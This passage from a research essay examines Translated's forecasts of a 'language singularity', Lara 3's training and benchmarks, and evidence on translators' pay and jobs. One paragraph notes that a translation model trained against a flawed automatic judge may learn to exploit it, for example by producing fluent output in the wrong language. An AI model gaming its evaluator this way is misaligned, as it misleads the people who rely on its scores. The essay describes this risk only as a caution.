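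Other research is mixed on whether reasoning helps translation. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) covers ten language directions and finds no significant benefit when general models reason before they translate. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) tests 12 models and finds that a little reasoning helps slightly and more adds almost nothing, unless the model was trained on the relevant field. Lara Think is a specialised model, so its gains are compatible with that exception.

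Lara 3, which Translated announced on 30 July 2026, addresses the last of Trombetti's three complaints. *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) calls the training method "learning by doing". The model still begins by imitating human translations. In a final phase, it receives a sentence and writes several translations that vary in style and wording. An automatic judge, which Translated built from the corrections and reasoning of professional reviewers, then marks what works and what doesn't in each version, down to single words. Training strengthens the choices that scored well and weakens the others, and the cycle repeats millions of times. All of this happens before customers use the model, so Lara 3 lacks what Trombetti wants from DVPS, the ability to learn from experience during use.

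The method depends on the judge. Kanojia and colleagues let automatic measures choose the best of many candidate translations, and in 154 of 3,277 documents the winner appeared to be in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian where the task was Kazakh. A few of these were false alarms. A model trained against a judge that misses such errors may learn to exploit the flaw. Lara uses a different judge, and the sensible safeguard is to have people assess the finished model, as Translated did.

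In the first of two blind tests, three professionals per language compared the outputs of Lara 3, Google Translate, DeepL, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol side by side and marked each as good or bad. An output passed if at least two called it good. The source texts came from WMT 2025 and included books, news and user conversations. Lara 3 had the highest pass rate, "edging out" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and clearly beating Google and DeepL. The second test used 200 English sentences from business content, translated into 21 languages. Lara 3 led in travel, and led by more than ten percentage points in technology and finance.

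With 200 sentences per language, a pass rate of 65% has a margin of error of almost 7 points either way. The overall lead in the business test is hard to explain by chance, but the ranking in any one language is much less certain. In July the company reported first place in all 21 languages. By October, when Lara 3 became generally available, Translated's *What's New?* (2026) put it first in 20.

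Translated ran these tests on its own product. It has published Lara 3's outputs on the WMT texts, so others can check them, which is more than it did for the 2022 chart. But the company warns customers in its playbook not to rely on public test sets such as WMT, which may have leaked into training data, and to be sceptical of vendors' comparisons, including its own. The business test may also favour Lara. Translated (2026) attributes Lara's lead in production to its ability to adapt to a customer's terminology and style, but does not say whether the other systems received the same material to adapt to.

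Lara 3's gains in speed and cost are easier to accept. In Translated's tests, it ran at 23 times the speed of Fable 5 and translated 3.75 times as much text for the same money. Its cost advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was only 13%. The playbook recommends that customers measure quality by TTE, the metric used in the 2022 forecast, but gives no TTE for Lara 3 or any other system.

Independent results agree with Translated's ranking of the older kind of system. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task. Google's Gemini 2.5 won most often in that year's human evaluation, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These results do not show whether Lara 3 beats the best general models.

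In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used an automatic judge to rank entries from the following year. Lara is not among the systems they list. Human translators who edited a machine's draft came first or second in all six language pairs they entered. Translators who started from scratch had an average rank of 13, behind about a dozen machines. Kim and colleagues caution that their judge may simply give higher scores to translations that stay close to the source. If human judges agree with the ranking, the time professionals spent editing in 2026 was still improving the machine's work.

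### Four dates

In the Pulse 2.0 interview, Trombetti said that Translated expected to reach the language singularity with its "next model", and that success would mean reaching it for all major language pairs by 2027 or 2028. He did not mention the early 2030s, and neither did Translated when it announced Lara 3.

| Date of forecast | What has to happen | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | A professional edits a machine's translation as fast as a colleague's | Around 2028 |
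| November 2024 | Top professionals review the AI's translation as fast as a peer's | 2025 |
| December 2025 | A translation requires no correction | Early 2030s |
| By August 2026 | AI-assisted translation equals that of top translators working alone, in all major language pairs | 2027 or 2028 |

No source reconciles the last two dates. Differences in wording may explain some of the gap. A translation that requires no correction is a higher standard than a colleague's, since colleagues make mistakes too, while "AI-assisted" translation could include a human editor, which would make it a much lower standard. Trombetti may also have become more optimistic after Lara 3, which Translated calls the largest improvement between two generations of the system. That improvement came from a new way of training, which would weaken his December 2025 argument that progress had to wait for a new architecture.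 He could settle the matter by showing the editing times for Lara 3. Without them there is little reason to prefer 2027 to 2032, and the one deadline that has already passed, 2025, was too early.

### Is translation still a predictor?

In January 2023 Trombetti called machine translation a good predictor of what was coming next in AI. The flattened curve tested that claim, because general models were improving faster at the same time.

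The evaluation organisation METR tracks AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reported that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole series, but every 131 days for models since 2023. Even the updated test had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Another METR report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

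Taken as a guide to the rest of AI, the editing-time curve would have predicted a slowdown there too, but METR's figures of January 2026 show a speed-up. Translation could still be an early warning of a slowdown to come, but the transformer took only a year to get from translation to the first GPT, and a prediction with no stated delay can't be shown to be wrong. The general models that sped up also share the design that Trombetti blames, so whatever its limits are, they did not stop rapid progress in software.

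The influence between translation and general AI has also partly reversed. In a July 2025 webinar held by the translation-technology company Omniscien (2025), the MT researcher Philipp Koehn recalled that general language models took a long time to overtake dedicated MT. Now that they have, translation companies adapt methods from general AI. Lara is a large language model, and "learning by doing" is a form of reinforcement learning, which was already well established outside translation. Progress in translation was a good predictor of progress in the rest of AI during the years when the new methods came from translation.

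The contrast between the two series is still weaker than it looks, because they use different scales. Suppose TTE falls from 2 seconds to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. On Trombetti's chart, the curve flattens. But the time above his 1-second minimum halves at each step, which is steady progress by METR's method of counting doublings and halvings. A time horizon has no such limit and can keep doubling.

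*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this problem affects every measure of AI. None has units that always stand for the same amount of ability, as degrees do for temperature. Lewis thinks a benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but doubts that it can show how much better, which claims about acceleration or "hitting the wall" require.

The two measures also test different things. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a computer can check many of the answers. Translation has no such test, because a sentence can be translated well in many ways. METR's time horizon is the length of task at which a model fails half of its attempts, whereas a translator has to find and fix every error, so editing time depends on how often the machine makes one. A model can learn to do much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

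## What Trombetti expects for translators and society, and the evidence so far

Trombetti calls the way Translated works a "symbiosis" between humans and machines. Translators correct the machine's drafts, the system learns from the corrections, and its next drafts need less work, so the same people can translate more text. He thinks the language singularity can't be reached without this loop.

His main example is Airbnb. In Slator's *Translated CEO Marco Trombetti on their Singularity in AI research* (2022), he said that human translators handled Airbnb's content in the first year while an adaptive model learned from their corrections. By the end of that year, the model beat Google Translate nine times out of ten on Airbnb's material. Airbnb then made translation the default for 700 million reviews and 7 million listings in 62 languages, and visitors now click a button to see the original.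 Humans translate about 1% of the content, and Trombetti said this work was probably still the largest contract in the industry.

He said that people would have needed "300 man years" for the whole job, at a cost of billions. Those two figures don't fit together. In The Guardian's *‘Being Human Helps’* (2026), Trombetti puts an unaided translator's output at about 3,000 words a day. At that rate, 300 working years of 250 days each would produce 225 million words, or about a third of a word per review in a single language. The real number of working years must be far higher, which helps his argument, because nobody would have paid people to translate all those reviews and so the machine took few jobs by doing it.

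Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators* gives a more pessimistic account of the same loop, in which translators' edits train the machine until nobody needs the translators. Trombetti said the Airbnb model cost the customer nothing extra because it learned while the translators did their job. Whether translators gain or lose from such a model depends largely on whether it translates text that would otherwise have gone untranslated or text that a customer used to pay them to translate.

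### Ten times the work, or none

Translated (2022) estimated that the language singularity would bring ten times as many requests for professional translation and at least 100 times the demand for machine translation. The company based this estimate on customers who were adding languages as costs fell, but it published no calculation.

Trombetti also told MultiLingual that there would be ten times as much work for cultural mediators, people who adapt a message to what another culture expects. He thought translators would move into that role and into helping machines improve. An hour of their work would then yield "billions of words" instead of 500. But if an hour of teaching a machine yields even one billion words, it matches the output of two million hours of ordinary translation, and almost no translators would be needed even if demand grew tenfold. So translators would benefit only if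 customers keep wanting human work beyond what it takes to train the machine.

The company wrote in the same press release, "Machines won't ever replace humans." Yet Trombetti told MultiLingual that at the language singularity the machine will, by definition, produce better language than a single human can. The human in his definition is the professional who writes the first version. He reconciles the two claims by giving translators other work. He told Slator that the industry would go from "human-first" to "MT everything", with translators improving the machine afterwards, and he leaves creativity, emotions and cultural differences to people.

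By 2026 this sounded more like an intention than a prediction. Trombetti told Pulse 2.0 that he is "not interested in automating translators out of work" and that designers have to keep humans essential to the system. Translated can design its own products that way, but its customers choose what to pay for, and they have little reason to pay for a human check that finds no errors.

Vasco Pedro, the chief executive of Unbabel, a rival in Lisbon, drew the opposite conclusion nine days after Translated launched Lara. CNBC's *Startup CEO says humans won't be needed for translation in 3 years* (2024) reported his forecast when Unbabel introduced Widn.AI, a service that works without human editors. Barry's *Translation Sector Will Have No Need of Human Editors in Three Years* quotes Pedro as saying that people kept only a "razor thin" advantage, in the hardest cases. He still expected humans to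 be responsible for getting translations made and delivered.

Pedro and Trombetti largely agreed about the technology, since Translated expected to reach the language singularity in 2025, but they disagreed about what customers would buy afterwards. Each forecast suited the forecaster's business. Pedro was launching a product without editors, while Trombetti's company sells the work of a network that now has more than 400,000 translators.

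### What faster editing does to pay

Trombetti explained to Slator how Translated shares the gains from MT. If MT halves a translator's time, the company might cut the rate per word by only 25%, so that translators "earn 25 more percent per hour". In that example, hourly pay would rise by 50%, because translators would earn three quarters of the money in half the time (0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5). For a rise of 25%, Translated would have to cut the rate by 37.5%. The 2022 press release also gives 25% as the average rise in translators' pay, so he may have attached that average to the wrong example.

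Hourly pay is only part of the story, though. Take a translator who works 100 hours a month, translates 500 words an hour and charges 10 cents a word:

| Case | Words | Hours | Monthly income | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No MT | 50,000 | 100 | $5,000 | $50 |
| MT, rate cut by 25%, same volume | 50,000 | 50 | $3,750 | $75 |
| MT, rate cut by 25%, a third more words | 66,667 | 67 | $5,000 | $75 |
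| MT, rate cut by 25%, twice the words | 100,000 | 100 | $7,500 | $75 |
| MT, rate cut by 50%, same volume | 50,000 | 50 | $2,500 | $50 |

If the volume of work doesn't grow, the translator loses a quarter of her income and gains 50 free hours, which she may not want. To earn what she did before, she has to translate a third more words. One translator can get them by taking work from another, but the profession as a whole can get them only if customers order more. Trombetti's optimism about pay therefore depends on his forecast of demand.

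Translators' hourly pay also depends on how much time they save. Federico and colleagues measured an average saving of 27% in 2012, which would have left hourly pay almost unchanged after a 25% rate cut. The translator who saved only 4% would have earned 22% less per hour. Machine translation is much better now, but Laura Radosh, who translates from German in Berlin, told The Guardian that post-editing took her as long as translating from scratch.

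Other companies have cut rates by much more than a quarter. Translators interviewed in the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported cuts of about 50% for legal, financial and academic texts. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. These are individual accounts, and Translated may well pay better than the agencies they describe. Translated says that translators who embraced MT early have tripled or quadrupled their revenue in seven years, but that group probably includes few of the people who gave up translating.

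The rate cuts could damage the symbiosis. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing work, and less skilled people are taking their place. Trombetti said he shares the gains so that the best translators will join, because the machine learns from their corrections. If the industry drives those translators away, it will train its systems on worse corrections.

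### Jobs and income

In the United States, growth in the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010, when Google Translate became popular. According to the Financial Times, the number has fallen markedly in the last five years, and translators' share of all employment is almost 20% below its peak. For the first time, their typical wage is consistently below the average for the whole economy. These figures leave out freelancers, who seem to have fared no better. The Online Labour Index, which tracks online marketplaces, shows that new translation projects fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

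The timing alone doesn't prove that MT was the cause. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) provides stronger evidence by comparing local labour markets in the US after Google launched its translation app. Translator employment declined in areas where more people adopted Google Translate, and better MT also reduced demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs. A comparison between areas could miss new work that MT creates elsewhere, since a translator can work on Airbnb's texts from anywhere. Still, the study is the best evidence here on cause and effect, and it goes against Trombetti's expectations.

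The *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (ELIS Research, 2025) draws on answers from 654 freelancers and 179 language companies about 2024. Half of the companies lost revenue, by 19% on average, while 18% grew, by 16% on average. Among the freelancers, 53% questioned their future in the job and 23% were considering giving up freelance work. ELIS Research warns that the answers reflect opinion and mood, and that they come mainly from freelancers and small companies, which the downturn has hit harder than large companies. A less subjective finding is that the companies' gross margin on translation stayed at 38% while prices fell, which suggests that they passed much of the fall on to their translators.

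Surveys by professional bodies are consistent with this, but they mostly record fears. In Britain, 84% of translators expected lower demand and pay, The Guardian reports, and in France 79% saw AI as a threat to all or part of their work. Radosh's requests have already fallen from about four a month to one, and she has taken a part-time bookkeeping job. Book translation has held up better. German publishers published 8,765 translated titles in 2024, a historically high 15% of their output.

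樊 (2026), in the Southern Metropolis Daily article *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, cites data from a Chinese national industry report. Machines now handle nearly 30% of translation jobs on their own, and people post-edit machine output in about another 40%. The number of translators is still growing by 0.9% a year, to about 6.87 million, but the industry's output fell in 2025. The output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation, so some of the missing money has probably gone to them.

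### Is the market growing?

Slator's figures show the same shift of money towards technology. *Inside the USD 30 Billion Language Solutions and AI Market* puts the world market at $30.85 billion in 2025, down 2.7%. Traditional language service companies lost 5.1%, while technology platforms grew by nearly 20%. Slator's earlier *How Big Is the Translation Industry* put the market at $27.03 billion in 2023, down 3.07%. Part of the increase between the two estimates comes from a wider definition of the market, which Slator (2025) expanded to include things like multilingual content generation. A broader count in the *2026 Annual Global Market Report* (2026) shows growth from $50 billion in 2018 to $71.7 billion in 2024.

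All of these estimates measure money, but Trombetti's forecast is about the amount of translation. If prices fell by 25% while revenue fell by 2.7%, the volume of work would rise by 30%. If prices fell by half with the same drop in revenue, it would almost double. Part of the boom he expects could therefore be under way without showing in the revenue figures. He would then be right about demand, but the extra work would do little for translators if it didn't raise their income.

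The tenfold forecast can't have failed yet, because it depends on a language singularity that Translated has not announced. But editing time fell for more than a decade, and if cheaper translation creates more paid work for people than it removes, as the forecast assumes, American translators should have gained jobs in those years.

Pedro's forecast, which runs until November 2027, also looks doubtful. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* reports that between 90% and 98% of survey respondents who used MT or language models did at least some post-editing. Among language service companies, 84% had clients who asked for human editing of AI output. But the Financial Times has heard that more companies are dropping the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's output.

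There are some signs of the new roles that Trombetti predicted. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026*, a 2026 presentation by Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), describes some linguists branching out into cultural mediation, marketing and advisory work. It does not count how many have made the move, and CIOL members also report falling rates and lost work. Teaching machines is easier to measure. Slator's *Data-for-Ai as a Growth Opportunity for Language Solutions Integrators* values the market for AI training and testing data at about $9.3 billion in 2026 and expects it to grow by 18% a year. At that rate it would take 14 years to grow tenfold. Linguists get only part of the money, since the figure also covers datasets and software platforms.

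### Energy, universal income and AI risk

Trombetti expects the change to reach far beyond translation. He told MultiLingual that people have until now created wealth with their time, and that after the singularity they will create it with the energy they put into machines. He thinks that power will go to those who control the energy, that education systems are too slow to keep up, and that a universal income is the likely answer.

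This is hard to reconcile with his promise to translators, because a universal income is meant to help people who can no longer live from their work. Perhaps he thinks translators will adapt while others can't, but nothing in their recent earnings suggests they will be an exception.

Trombetti comes closest to discussing the loss of control over AI in *Evolving Doors*, an essay for Translated's research centre. He writes that no physical law confines intelligence to the human level and that machines may develop abilities people cannot comprehend. To govern the consequences, he says, people will have to give such systems a "super-alignment" that ties their abilities to basic human values, but he does not explain how.

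In the essay, Trombetti also worries that AI will reason in an American way whatever language it writes in, because 70% to 95% of the text used to train large language models is English. He asks who is responsible for text that machines write, and suggests that if people contributed at least 10%, the text should be treated as human and humans should be responsible for it. He also imagines future brain implants that convey ideas without language, and expects there will eventually be "strong arguments" for them. Such implants would presumably end much of the demand for translation that he forecasts.

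There is even less evidence of Trombetti's views on regulation. Refactoring's *Combining AI and Human Work*, a podcast interview, includes about 11 minutes on AI risks and regulation, but its public summary is about symbiosis and the history of MT. Trombetti also discussed the ethics of automation with the Italian journalist Riccardo Luna in early 2026. Translated's *Where AI Began* (2026), the company's account of that conversation, gives his view that technology should amplify humans and mentions neither regulation nor catastrophic risk. He has said little in print about either, which is surprising for someone who expects AGI to follow so soon after the language singularity.
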